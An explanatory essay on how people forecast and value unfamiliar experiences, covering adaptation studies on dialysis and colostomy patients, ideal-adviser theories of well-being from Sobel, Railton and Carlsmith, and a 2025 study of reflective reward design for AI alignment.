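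Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and cheerful patients might have been more likely to volunteer. To check, the researchers gave a short questionnaire to patients who had declined. Those who answered rated their typical mood at 0.74, about the same as the participants did. Every patient had been on dialysis for at least three months, so the healthy people could have been right about the first few weeks, though the researchers had asked most of them to imagine a year or more.

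Patients may also use the scale differently, calling a mood "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a test of this in people with diabetes or emphysema. Before rating the illness, patients and healthy people rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. If the patients had lowered their standards, they should have rated these circumstances more generously than healthy people did. They didn't, but they still rated their own illness as less bad than healthy people rated it.

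### Whether the question causes the error

Suppose a researcher asks a football fan how she will feel in general a week after her team loses the final. She may take this as a question about the defeat and answer "miserable". A week after the loss, the researcher asks how she feels in general, without mentioning football. She thinks about her work and her lunch and says she feels fine. Her forecast looks badly wrong because the two answers are about different things.

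Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that this misunderstanding explains part of the usual finding that people overestimate how strongly they will feel. When they asked people to predict, and later report, their feelings about the event itself, people predicted the intensity of those feelings more accurately. They also pooled earlier studies and found a similar pattern. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the pooled analysis omitted many contrary studies, miscoded some of those it included, and merged conditions that experimenters had designed to have opposite effects. Levine's group answered in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern held after they made the exclusions and changes their critics had recommended. The two sides disagree mostly about intensity, since Levine's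 group accepted that people may overestimate how long a feeling will last.

This criticism seems to apply less to the dialysis result than to most others. The healthy people had to divide a whole week among five moods, which is hard to mistake for a question about how they would feel while thinking about dialysis. But they had just read a description of dialysis, so it was probably on their minds more than it would be on a patient's during an average week.

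Even if the wording explains much of the error in experiments, people may make the same substitution in real decisions. A man whose surgeon recommends removing part of his bowel needs to know what his life as a whole will be like afterwards. If he instead asks himself how he will feel about the operation, he may answer correctly and still refuse surgery that would have left him reasonably content.

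### Asking someone who has been there

Dougherty and colleagues' Mystery Closet suggests that people who struggle to imagine an experience could ask those who have already had it. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) tested this with undergraduates. In the first experiment, each woman went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, some women saw the man's photograph and a profile he had written, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, then saw the information given to the other group, so that all the women knew the same things before their dates.

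According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, women who relied on a stranger's report made errors about half as large as those of women who relied on the photograph and profile. The sample was small (25 in the paper's abstract, 33 women in press accounts). In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story, supposedly so that somebody could classify their personalities, and all received the same unflattering classification. Students who knew only how another student had reacted to it predicted their own reactions with errors 63% smaller than those of students who had read full descriptions of the personality types.

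The wording problem that Levine's group raised should not matter much for the speed dates, because the forecast and the later rating were both about the date. Three-quarters of the women did not believe the result and thought the profile and photograph would have helped them more.

A stranger's report helps because it covers whatever the forecaster would have failed to imagine, such as an awkward silence or a good joke. But this method depends on people reacting alike. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* reports Gilbert's view that it does poorly on the rare questions where responses vary widely, such as one's favourite number. Five minutes with a student in the same university town also differs greatly from a new career or the loss of a limb. A person reporting on a longer experience may have changed, so her report would describe how the life feels to someone already used to it.

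### Changing one's mind about a road charge and a machine

In January 2006 Stockholm began a seven-month trial of charging drivers between 10 and 20 kronor each time they crossed into or out of the inner city. Before the trial, about a third of residents told pollsters they supported the charge. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and in a referendum that September about 53% of valid votes in the city were for keeping the charge. In later surveys, around two-thirds supported it.

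Some people probably expected the charge to do nothing for congestion, then changed their minds when they saw emptier streets. They already valued a quick journey, so the trial only corrected their belief about how to get one. Others may have got used to paying, so that a charge they resented in January was routine by June. A few may have come to care about something new, such as a quieter city centre. Status quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever arrangement is already in place, would also raise support for the charge once it existed, even if nobody had learned anything.

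The polls don't show how many people belonged to each group, because they surveyed different people at different times and the public argument about the charge also changed. Asking people why they changed their minds doesn't help much either. Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher who worked on the charge, later reported that many of those people believed they had supported it all along, so they couldn't explain why their opinion had changed.

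Philosophers have encountered status quo bias in a thought experiment that nobody can try out. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give a person any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank, convinced that they were real. He expected readers to refuse to plug in and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. When Dan Weijers (2014) asked students about Nozick's version, 84% refused to plug in.

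Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking students to suppose that they had been living in such a machine by mistake and could now stay or return to their real lives. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, most should choose to leave. When he gave no details of their real lives, 46% chose to stay. Half chose to stay when he said they were really rich artists in Monaco, and 87% did when he said they were really in a maximum-security prison.

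De Brigard took this as evidence that status quo bias explains much of people's refusal of Nozick's offer. His result doesn't show that people are indifferent to reality, because a student who imagines staying may be doing so out of attachment to the friends she believes she has, and that attachment is a value. Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent about half his life in the machine, and a small majority, 55%, thought he should choose the machine. People's answers therefore depend heavily on where the person in the question starts, much as the gamblers' preferences depended on whether they were choosing or naming a price. Nobody can try the machine before judging it, the way Stockholm's drivers tried the congestion charge for seven months before voting on it.

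### Two verdicts from people who have lived with a colostomy

In a colostomy, surgeons bring the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Some patients keep the colostomy permanently, and others later have it reversed. Former patients seem ideally suited to compare life with and without the bag, because they have experienced both. John Stuart Mill thought that people who have known two pleasures are the right judges between them.

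For *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues surveyed 195 patients by mail, 100 of whom had had their colostomies reversed, and 567 members of the public online. Their main measure was the *time trade-off*, which asks how much of a given span of life a person would give up to spend the rest in normal health. Someone who would give up two years out of ten values life with the condition at 0.8. On average, current patients valued life with a colostomy at 0.84, former patients at 0.64 and the public at 0.63, according to figures reproduced in *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* (Jeong and Cairns, 2016). Over ten years, current patients would give up about 19 months and former patients about 43.

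Following Gilbert's advice to ask somebody who has been there therefore leads to different answers depending on whether one asks current or former patients. The former patients had months or years of experience, yet they agreed with people who had none. *The effect of past and present illness experience on health state valuations* reports a similar pattern for illness in general. Past illness did not affect how people valued states of health, but there was some evidence that people in poor health at the time gave higher values.

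*Misremembering colostomies?* suggests that the former patients did not answer from memory, and may instead have reasoned that a colostomy must have made life much worse. Other patients do seem to remember illness as worse than they found it at the time. In *Breast cancer survivors` recollection of their quality of life*, women recalled their earlier condition as worse than they had originally rated it on seven of ten scales. On the scale for work and daily activities, their average rating had been 72 out of 100, and they remembered it as 41. But their recollection of overall quality of life was not significantly different from the original rating, so remembering particular symptoms as worse may not explain why people judge their overall quality of life to have been low.

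Alternatively, the former patients may have remembered correctly and had a worse time. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed 71 people after a colostomy or a similar operation, which was reversible for 41 of them and permanent for 30. Between one week and six months after they left hospital, average life satisfaction on a seven-point scale rose from 4.06 to 4.52 in the permanent group and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 in the reversible group. The two groups reported similar trouble with symptoms. The researchers suggest that hope hindered the reversible group, because people who expect to recover may not bother to adjust.

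By six months, only 14 reversible and 19 permanent patients remained in the comparison, so this is weak evidence about how large the difference is. It still affects how to interpret the earlier survey. All the former patients had colostomies that surgeons could reverse, and many of the current patients probably did not. The former patients may never have got used to living with a colostomy, in which case their lower figure could be accurate.

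### Correction, adaptation or a new value

If people undervalue life with a disability because they expect to be miserable, showing them that they would adapt should make them value it more. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an exercise designed to show people this. People thought about good and bad events in their own past and whether their feelings had lasted as long as they had expected. Afterwards they gave higher ratings to the quality of life of people with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg. The researchers then tested whether the exercise changed what people would sacrifice to avoid a disability. They used the time trade-off and the *standard gamble*, in which people say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. Neither measure changed significantly for any of four conditions.

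So these people corrected their forecast without changing their preference. The exercise may have been too brief to affect a large decision, but patients whose moods have actually adapted to their condition would still prefer to be without it. Colostomy patients whose moods resembled those of other people would give up a median of 18 of 120 months of life to be rid of the bag, and many dialysis patients would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

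Loewenstein and Ubel explain this by pointing out that people value things that their mood doesn't reflect. For example, people want to be able to travel or work even in weeks when they do neither. In a study of how people want to die, three-quarters of respondents would give up some healthy life to improve their last month in at least one scenario. The median trade for improving one aspect of that month, such as pain or support for the family, was more than seven months of healthy life. A person who only added up expected moods would not give up that much time to improve a single month.

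These findings suggest ways to tell why a person's verdict changed. If the earlier verdict rested on a mistaken belief, accurate information should change it before the person has the experience. For example, the opponents in Stockholm would have switched sides after reading traffic figures from another city. If the person adapted, the change should take time and may fade when the condition ends. Someone who has acquired a new value should be able to name it and should act on it in other situations. If a kidney patient says that illness taught her to care more about friends than promotion, we could see whether she still turns down promotions after a successful transplant.

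By these tests, the colostomy figures look more like adaptation than a lasting lesson or a new value, because the higher valuation seems to disappear after the reversal. But nobody has shown that the former patients ever held that higher valuation. Showing this would require asking the same people for their valuations and reasons before the operation, while they had the bag, and after the reversal.

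Even then, a person's rating could change because their standard has changed. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* illustrates this with an imaginary patient called Bill, who rates his health at five out of ten. Looking back, he rates his health six months ago at nine, because he remembers being less ill than he is now. He believes he called it a six at the time, when he didn't know how bad the symptoms could get. His doctor's notes show that he actually gave it a three, partly because of anxiety he has since forgotten. Bill has improved by two points compared with the rating in the notes, but declined by four compared with the nine he gives looking back. Asking him to rate his past health by his current standard would correct for the change in standard if his memory were accurate, but he has forgotten how he felt.

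Patients and healthy people sometimes disagree about a condition even though both are sincere and neither has made a factual error. *It must be awful for them* (2006) argues that the two groups may judge the condition from different starting points, in which case it may be too simple to say that either has the value wrong. Health services still have to choose whose values to use. Kahneman (2008) pointed out in a lecture that Britain consults the public about states of health, and he raised the possibility that their answers partly measure fear. For colostomies, using the public's values makes it easier to justify preventing the condition and harder to justify keeping alive the people who have it. Sparing someone ten years with a colostomy is worth 3.7 years of healthy life by the public's figures and 1.6 by current patients' figures. Giving someone ten more years of life with a colostomy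 is worth 6.3 healthy years by the public's figures and 8.4 by the patients'.

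## Would a fully informed version of a person settle what they value?

The patients, former patients and members of the public who disagreed about life with a colostomy may each have been missing something. A fully informed version of a person would know exactly what each life is like, forget nothing and reason without mistakes. Several philosophers have held that what is good for a person is what this version of her would want for her. If they are right, there can be a correct answer about whether an outcome she cannot imagine would be good for her, because her informed self would know what that outcome is like.

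### From better information to an ideal adviser

Giving people what they actually desire can harm them. In an example from Luke Muehlhauser and his co-author Williamson, a man reaches for a glass because he thinks it holds water, but it holds bleach. One response is to go by what people would desire if they were better informed. Henry Sidgwick considered this idea in 1874, suggesting that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of the acts open to him. In Richard Brandt's 1979 version, a life goes well for a person to the extent that it satisfies the desires he would have if he were fully informed.

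This handles the bleach case but fails in a more trivial one. Someone who wants to see a film needs to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows, so she doesn't want to look it up. Peter Railton's account (1986) avoids the problem by asking what the informed self would want *for* the actual one. On Railton's view, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and made no errors in his thinking or in his choice of means. As an adviser, the informed self can recommend checking the film times without wanting to check them herself. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, called these accounts Ideal Advisor theories.

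Full-information theories are appealing partly because they tie a person's good to what motivates her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should care about her own good if it need have nothing to do with what moves her. The theories add that motives formed with more knowledge are better.

They also seem well suited to outcomes that a person can't imagine. The adviser of Paul's prospective parent knows what it is like for her to raise a child and what it is like to have none, and can compare the two. Rosati describes the hope as taking a bird's-eye view of one's possible lives. The fruit buyer's adviser would also know about the allergic reaction missing from the buyer's list. Some versions of the theory require less knowledge. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no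 false beliefs, and Lewis only that she imagine the options accurately.

An adviser can serve either as a definition of a person's good or as a way of estimating it. Muehlhauser and Williamson are interested in the estimate, because Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would have an AI work out something similar for all of humanity. One clear failure refutes a definition, but an estimate can occasionally be wrong and still be useful, so several of the objections below count much more heavily against the definition.

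### Advisers who disagree with each other

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. One of his reasons is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many informed selves. The informed version of Ruth at 30 might tell her to emigrate, while the one at 70 might tell her to stay near her sister. Picking one of them seems arbitrary, and the claim that full information would bring them all to agree needs its own argument.

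Muehlhauser and Williamson propose a parliament of informed selves, a model inspired by Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate versions of the person extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and these versions would vote and trade with one another. In a comment on their post, Yudkowsky called this the best model so far. He wrote that he had planned from the start to evaluate a spread of possible selves, limited only by how many the available hardware can model.

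More hardware would not tell anyone which voting rule to use, however. Suppose three informed Ruths score the two lives out of ten:

| | Emigrate | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth at 30 | 6 | 5 |
| Ruth at 50 | 6 | 5 |
| Ruth at 70 | 1 | 9 |

Under a majority vote, she goes abroad by two to one. If the scores are added, she stays at home by 19 to 13, but this works only if a point means the same to each Ruth, and philosophers have long doubted that such comparisons make sense even between different people. If the members can trade, the oldest may win the vote by conceding something else. One reader of the post asked why anybody should let a parliament have the final say within one person when nobody accepts that between people. Pettigrew's weighted average of a person's selves faces the same difficulty.

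In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist holds that how a person feels about a life while she is leading it counts, and that how she would have felt had she never led it is irrelevant. The view of Ruth at 70 in her sister's town would then not count in judging the value of a life abroad. This removes many of the conflicts between selves, but it gives full authority to people who have adapted, and a person deciding whether to become one of them may not want to give them that authority.

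### Tasting one life without spoiling the next

Sobel also argued that some lives can be judged only from experience, and that experiencing one life can make a person unfit to experience another without bias. In his example, an adviser who must compare all the first kisses a person might have had can experience only one of them as someone who has never kissed anyone. The same problem arises with the life of a fisherman who has never left his island or wondered about leaving. Even if she lived in his hut, an adviser who had spent ten lifetimes in cities couldn't experience his life as he does. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's conclusion that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

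People who test ice cream mostly solve a similar problem by cleansing the palate between flavours and changing the order from one test to the next. Nothing comparable removes the effects of a twenty-year marriage, so Sobel considered having the adviser lose all memory of each life before living the next, then get every memory back at the end.

Sobel doubted that this would work. When the memories return, the adviser considers each life while also remembering all the others, and suddenly remembering a life in this way may be very different from living it. He also suggested that the process might drive the adviser mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone who could stay sane through it would be too different from the original person to advise that person.

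Gwern, who reconstructed Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism*, objects that this assumes the adviser has an ordinary human's breaking point. A much more powerful mind might hold ten thousand lives in memory without strain. Loeb had appealed to the laws of psychology against such replies, but Gwern answers that those laws describe only the minds we happen to have, and physics allows many others. That seems right, but it also makes the adviser less like the person, and a mind that can take in the deaths of ten thousand children without strain is an odd guide to whether Ruth should have a child.

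A parliament needs no amnesia because each member leads only one life. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit the drawback that no member can then compare her life with all the others. They also note that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her mad, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad when they voted. Detailed simulations of people, they add, might also be beings who can be wronged.

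Yudkowsky questioned the demand that an adviser have experience of the lives it judges. A version of him addicted to heroin would think that heroin is a wonderful idea. He wants his adviser to know this, but not to treat the addict's craving as a reason for giving him heroin. He would prefer an adviser who applies his present values to possible future experiences, including any value he now places on satisfying new desires. Anton Tupa, whose thesis Gwern summarises, similarly argues that an adviser can assess a life from facts about it, without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Dougherty and colleagues made much the same point about a year in solitary confinement.

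The heroin case is persuasive because we already know which of the two selves to believe. Parenthood also creates strong new attachments, but few people would dismiss a mother's love for her daughter as a mere effect of exposure. Yudkowsky saw that he had only shifted the difficulty to building an adviser who cares about future selves without simply taking over their impulses. He added that he had no good idea how an adviser could have values about conscious experiences without being conscious.

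How serious these objections are depends on how accurate the adviser has to be. Gwern traces Sobel's argument to the premise that the method must never err, and rejects that premise. One reader had offered an easy comparison in which Alice spends a day reading a good book, Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons, and Alice's day is better. Gwern replied that people can also see at a glance that some computer programs will stop, although Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell this for every program. Easy cases therefore don't show that a definition works for every pair of lives, but they may be enough for someone who only needs to help people avoid obviously bad outcomes. Another reader suggested that some pairs of lives have no ranking, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

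### An adviser who finds ordinary life not worth living

After centuries of perfect understanding, a person's fully informed self might see her ordinary self's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. Sobel worries that the informed self would reach this verdict by comparing that life with her own, when the ordinary life might be perfectly good in its own right.

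Yudkowsky thought that this objection relied on a known quirk of human judgment. According to the psychological theory called prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and a loss hurts roughly 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Suppose that 0 marks a life barely worth living, the adviser's own life is worth 100 and her original's is worth 60. If the adviser judges her original's life as a loss from 100, and losses count double, it comes out at −80, even though it is worth 60 when measured from 0 and is therefore worth living.

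An adviser who judges by gains and losses is also inconsistent, because experimenters can lead people who judge this way into circular preferences. Yudkowsky's adviser would therefore need to evaluate outcomes independently of her own position. He would also give her an accurate model of the original person's reactions, so that she would understand how much joy a modest improvement would bring that person. Another reader pointed out that an adviser with the means to become so much better off would presumably recommend making the original person better off too.

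This reply works better than the others. Muehlhauser and Williamson were less sure that their parliament could meet the objection, since its members might share the bias. Yudkowsky's reply assumes that there is a fixed point above which a life is worth living, and philosophers disagree about where it lies. But healthy people similarly misjudge the well-being of dialysis patients, and nobody concludes from this that the patients have no true level of well-being.

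### Whether the adviser still speaks for the person

Even a sane and consistent adviser may have come to care about different things from the person she advises. Rosati doubted that one person could combine the viewpoints of very different lives, and she asked why the actual person should accept the judgment of someone so changed by information. This matters because the theory was meant to connect a person's good with her own concerns. According to Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the standards for judging how well someone's life goes must not be completely alien to her own ends.

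Defenders reply that people often welcome such changes. Gwern reports that a thesis by Beaulieu makes this case against Rosati, and adds that a good enough memory would let the adviser appreciate each viewpoint in turn. Sobel, too, thinks that something can be a person's own good even if they do not actually desire it. Someone who has never wanted pineapple but would love it if they tasted it has a real connection with pineapple. Travellers ask locals which restaurants are good, and do not feel that the resulting desires are somebody else's.

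These examples involve very little change. The person who discovers pineapple keeps her friends, her politics and her other favourite foods, and she can still recognise her old wish for something nice to eat. The reply weakens as the adviser changes more. It is therefore weakest for lives very far from the person's own, which are the lives the theory seemed especially useful for judging.

### Why better information should count

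David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) raises a different objection, which would apply even if Sobel's and Rosati's problems had solutions. People check a watch's battery because the watch can be wrong about the time, and a fresh battery makes it more likely to be right. If the watch's reading *made* it whatever time it was, nobody would have a reason to check the battery. Ideal-adviser theories hold that the adviser's desires make things good for a person rather than merely detecting what is good, so they need a reason other than accuracy for improving the adviser.

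Enoch thought these theorists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to go by actual desires, since these move a person, but actual desires can lead someone to drink bleach. Informed desires give better answers. But if that is the only reason for choosing them, the theorist seems to be relying on a prior idea of which answers are right, and then the adviser's desires don't make them right. Enoch conceded that his argument leaves room for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, as several of these theorists do.

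Sobel replied that information matters because it lets a person accurately forecast what she is choosing. A woman might long to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, so in one sense she does not want the marriage she would actually get. An informed desire is for the thing as it really is. Likewise, the ice-cream tester can insist on a clean palate without a prior view about which flavour is best, and can run the whole test without knowing which flavour is in which tub. Sobel added that nobody rigging a theory to reach a favoured answer would choose an adviser whose wishes are so hard to discover.

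Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel had not given up his 1994 objections, but he wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible theory of well-being available. He seems to have explained why an adviser should know what the options are like, but his explanation covers only knowledge and experience. People usually also want an adviser to be calm, sympathetic, consistent and free from prejudice, and an accurate forecast of a marriage does not require all of that.

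### Joe and the mirrors

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's best guess about what makes things valuable was something like the ideal-adviser theory. He began to doubt it when he considered what a fully informed version of himself would be. No human brain could hold that much information, so he imagined a successor with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he called galaxy Joe.

Galaxy Joe shows Joe his ideal world. Light bounces in enormously complex patterns between tiny mirror-like machines, which are computing something Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe admits he can't explain the appeal, but says it is a bit like happiness and tries comparing it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see the point of that world, but Galaxy Joe gravely tells him that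 choosing it would be a colossal mistake.

By hypothesis, Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process. Carlsmith asks whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious that Joe can't see or has gone wrong, and is not sure there is an answer. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, suggests one reason to resist such advice. On his reading of Railton, an informed self can't reasonably want me to want something unless I have some rational way of coming to want it, so its advice is limited to what it can reliably convey to me. Galaxy Joe can't convey what is good about the mirrors. He can still ask Joe to trust him, as visitors to the Mystery Closet might ask a newcomer, but those visitors liked what they found, and their tastes were much like the newcomer's.

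The same difficulty arises for people with ordinary brains. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or mistakes in logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If full information includes reading the novel, her informed self is an egoist. She may now regard the book as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a more compelling way to live.

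One test for brainwashing is whether the method would have worked for any message. A speaker who could talk people into anything is a poor guide to what to believe. But people become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and we don't usually call that brainwashing. The novel isn't brainwashing by this test anyway, because it persuades through its content. The altruist also can't dismiss the novel for leading her away from the truth about what she values, since on this theory the truth is whatever her informed self would value.

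### Choosing the procedure

Carlsmith assumes that a person's beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together, and the adviser is supposed to make them coherent. If a person's values were instead written down in one place, like a line of code telling a machine to make paperclips, we would hardly need an adviser. We could read the line and check that it stayed the same however much knowledge we added. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing which procedure should produce the adviser.

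One might choose a procedure for settling what a person values without consulting her own attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, because it leaves her nothing more to learn about the world. But people might end up with different values depending on the order in which they learned things. It is also strange to defer to a being so different from the original. Few dog owners deciding whether to put down an old dog would ask what the dog would want if it were vastly more intelligent. And information will not settle every conflict between values. If no fact a person knows now settles how much loyalty matters compared with fairness, it is unclear why knowing all the facts would. Someone could add rules for weighing simple principles against strong intuitions, perhaps borrowing the preference for simplicity from physics. But physicists trust simple theories because such theories have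 often turned out to be true, and on this view there is no independent truth about value for simplicity to track.

The alternative is to use whatever procedure the person actually favours. Her adviser is then calm and sympathetic because she trusts those qualities. But people disagree about procedures as much as about anything else, and their choice may depend on something as trivial as the weather. This approach also gives their views about procedures an odd priority over their other views. Carlsmith's Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes that she did not want it. Most of us would side with the wish, but both are desires, and we need an argument for giving priority to the one about desires. People can also regret their choice of procedure. If Harriet's favoured method implied that she should stop caring about her children, she might reasonably conclude that something was wrong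 with the method, which she couldn't do if her present choice of method were beyond criticism.

Defining the right procedure as the one she would choose if she were better informed and had thought about it more is circular, because we would already need the right procedure for informing her. Requiring only that she approve of the procedure after going through it rules out too little, since a brainwashed person may approve of her brainwashing. Stopping at some fixed amount of thought looks arbitrary. Suppose we define a person's good as what ten copies of her would want after a thousand years of discussion, with ten more copies checking each step. A hundred copies might catch a mistake that ten would miss, and a thousand might catch one that a hundred would miss.

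Carlsmith discusses two responses to this problem. The procedures might converge, so that it matters little which one a person uses, though nobody has shown that they do. Or we can accept that what a person values is somewhat vague, as we accept that who counts as bald is vague. Galaxy Joe and his rivals may disagree about mirrors, but hardly any of them will want Joe to spend his life eating bricks, and that is enough to call brick-eating a mistake for him. Agreement of this kind could rule out many bad choices, but it probably would not be enough to decide between Ruth's two lives.

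A person who does not yet know what she wants may have reason to defer to these procedures anyway, because she gains if they converge and loses nothing if they don't. A reader of Carlsmith's objected that this argument does not extend to people who already know what they want. The altruist with the egoist novel, for example, has something to lose by deferring.

### What is left for the person to decide

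Carlsmith's Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. If Alfred learned this, he would stop taking it to the park for its own sake. Correcting a factual mistake like this is the easy case. An adviser could likewise correct Miriam's false belief about the vaccine without changing her dislike of flu. Yudkowsky treats the bleach case in much the same way. He would separate the man's beliefs from his aims, add the fact that the glass holds bleach, and work out the choice again. In practice, it may be very hard to separate a real person's beliefs from her aims, but the purpose of the correction is clear.

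Giovanni, another of Carlsmith's characters, thinks it wrong to let a child drown in front of him to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it acceptable to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and he sees no morally important difference between the two cases. These three opinions are inconsistent. An adviser could tell him what the money would do and make the distant child as vivid to him as the near one, which might change his mind. If it doesn't, he could become consistent by giving the money, by no longer minding about the drowning child, or by deciding that distance matters after all.

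Carlsmith says Giovanni would give up the claim that the cases are alike. Giovanni could hear this prediction and still decide to send the money. Carlsmith thinks people have to make some choices like this themselves, and that they partly create their values by making them. When a friend was distressed by the idea that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

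A fully informed version of a person can be a useful adviser without settling what that person values. The version Carlsmith trusts most is an imagined ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and watch how different choices would turn out. It has unlimited patience but is not much cleverer than he is, and it can't alter its own mind. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. As he imagines the ghost also copying itself, redesigning its mind and building civilisations, he still wants to know what it would find, but he becomes less sure that he should do what it says.

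## Do reflection and expertise improve judgments of new situations?

Carlsmith's ghost can take as long as it likes to see how each choice turns out, but a real person might think about an unfamiliar choice for an hour or argue about it with strangers for a weekend. Researchers have measured how this kind of thinking and arguing changes people's opinions, and have tested whether experts judge difficult cases better than other people do.

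### Improvement without an answer key

If Ruth thinks for a week about the overnight memory of a novel and changes her mind, she can't check whether her new answer is right, as a student can with arithmetic. Researchers have to look for indirect signs that it is better than the old one.

Ruth might give the same answer in March and in April, which suggests that it reflects more than her mood that day. Her answer might fit her other opinions. If she refuses the novel because she wouldn't have earned it, she should also hesitate over an implanted knowledge of French. She might answer the same way whether the company offers to "give" her a book or to "spare" her the reading. She might still approve of her decision a year later.

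All these signs can mislead. A bigot's opinions may be very stable. Carlsmith's Giovanni could become consistent by ceasing to care about the drowning child, and Paul's vampires all approve of having become vampires. The signs are more useful for finding faults. If Ruth's answer changes when the company rewords the same offer, at least one of her answers is a poor guide to what she values.

Thinking about the reasons for a choice can make people less satisfied with it later. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home, and asked some of them to write down beforehand why they liked or disliked each one. Those who wrote down reasons were more likely to pick a humorous poster over an art print. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, these students were less satisfied with their posters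 than the others. Wilson proposed that people find it easier to say why a cartoon is funny than why a Monet is beautiful, so listing reasons gives extra weight to whatever is easy to put into words. This is a particular worry with unfamiliar outcomes, because a person may not yet have words for what matters about them.

### A dialogue about respectful behaviour

Developers often train an AI system on ratings pooled from many people, and they usually collect those ratings as though everyone already had a preference to report. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, started instead from Fischhoff's idea that people work out their preferences about new things from a few broader values. They built a system that helps one person do this and then tries to judge new cases as that person would. If she wants an AI to behave respectfully, for example,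 the system goes through these steps:

1. It sorts recordings of an AI's behaviour into clusters of similar cases and shows her the most typical recording from each, so that she sees a variety.
2. She says in her own words whether each recording shows respect, and why.
3. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, reads her critiques. It guesses which features of the behaviour she is relying on and suggests others she could consider.
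4. She replies to the guesses and suggestions. If they have changed her idea of respect, she critiques the recordings again.
5. Once her view has settled, the model estimates how she would label a fresh set of recordings and asks her about the one where it is least certain.
6. The model then labels new cases, using the whole conversation as its guide. Its labels can serve as a reward function, a rule that scores an AI's behaviour during training.

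To find the least certain case, the system calculates

U = 1 − |p − q|

where p is the probability the model gives to "respectful" and q is the probability it gives to "disrespectful". A recording with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2. One with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9, so the system would ask about that one.

In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo watched a blue character move around a small grid and pick apples. The character and its three neighbours each owned an orchard. Participants talked to the system for about 16 minutes on average, then labelled 50 scenes as respectful or not. Blair and colleagues compared this reflective system with a version that saw examples chosen in the same way and the person's explanations, but never discussed them with the person. The reflective system predicted people's labels with 68% accuracy and the other version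 with 59%; guessing would score 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 5 to 13 percentage points.

The participants had very different ideas of respect. Between them they used 12 features, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard or picked up rubbish before taking apples, and only two participants used exactly the same set. A small neural network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%, no better than guessing.

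The second study asked nine people whom a self-driving car should harm when it couldn't avoid harming someone. Accuracy was 65% with reflection and 53% without, but with so few people the gain could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 to 27 points. A simple network trained on 30 of each person's labels reached 79%. The reflective system learned from only six examples, so it seems most useful when people disagree and nobody has time to label many cases.

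Neither study shows that reflection improved anyone's judgment. Accuracy here means success at predicting the labels a person gave after the dialogue, and no group gave labels without a dialogue. Only seven people in the first study and one in the second critiqued the recordings again, so much of the gain may have come from people explaining opinions they already had. Blair and colleagues note that the method helped even when people's opinions were fixed.

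In interviews, several participants said that the model's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. They may have discovered something they cared about, or they may have adopted an idea because the model mentioned it. Either way, their later labels would be easier to predict for a system that had seen the conversation. Researchers could begin to distinguish the two explanations by giving similar people different suggestions and asking them all again a month later. If their answers still followed the suggestions they had received, they would have adopted the model's ideas rather than discovered what they cared about.

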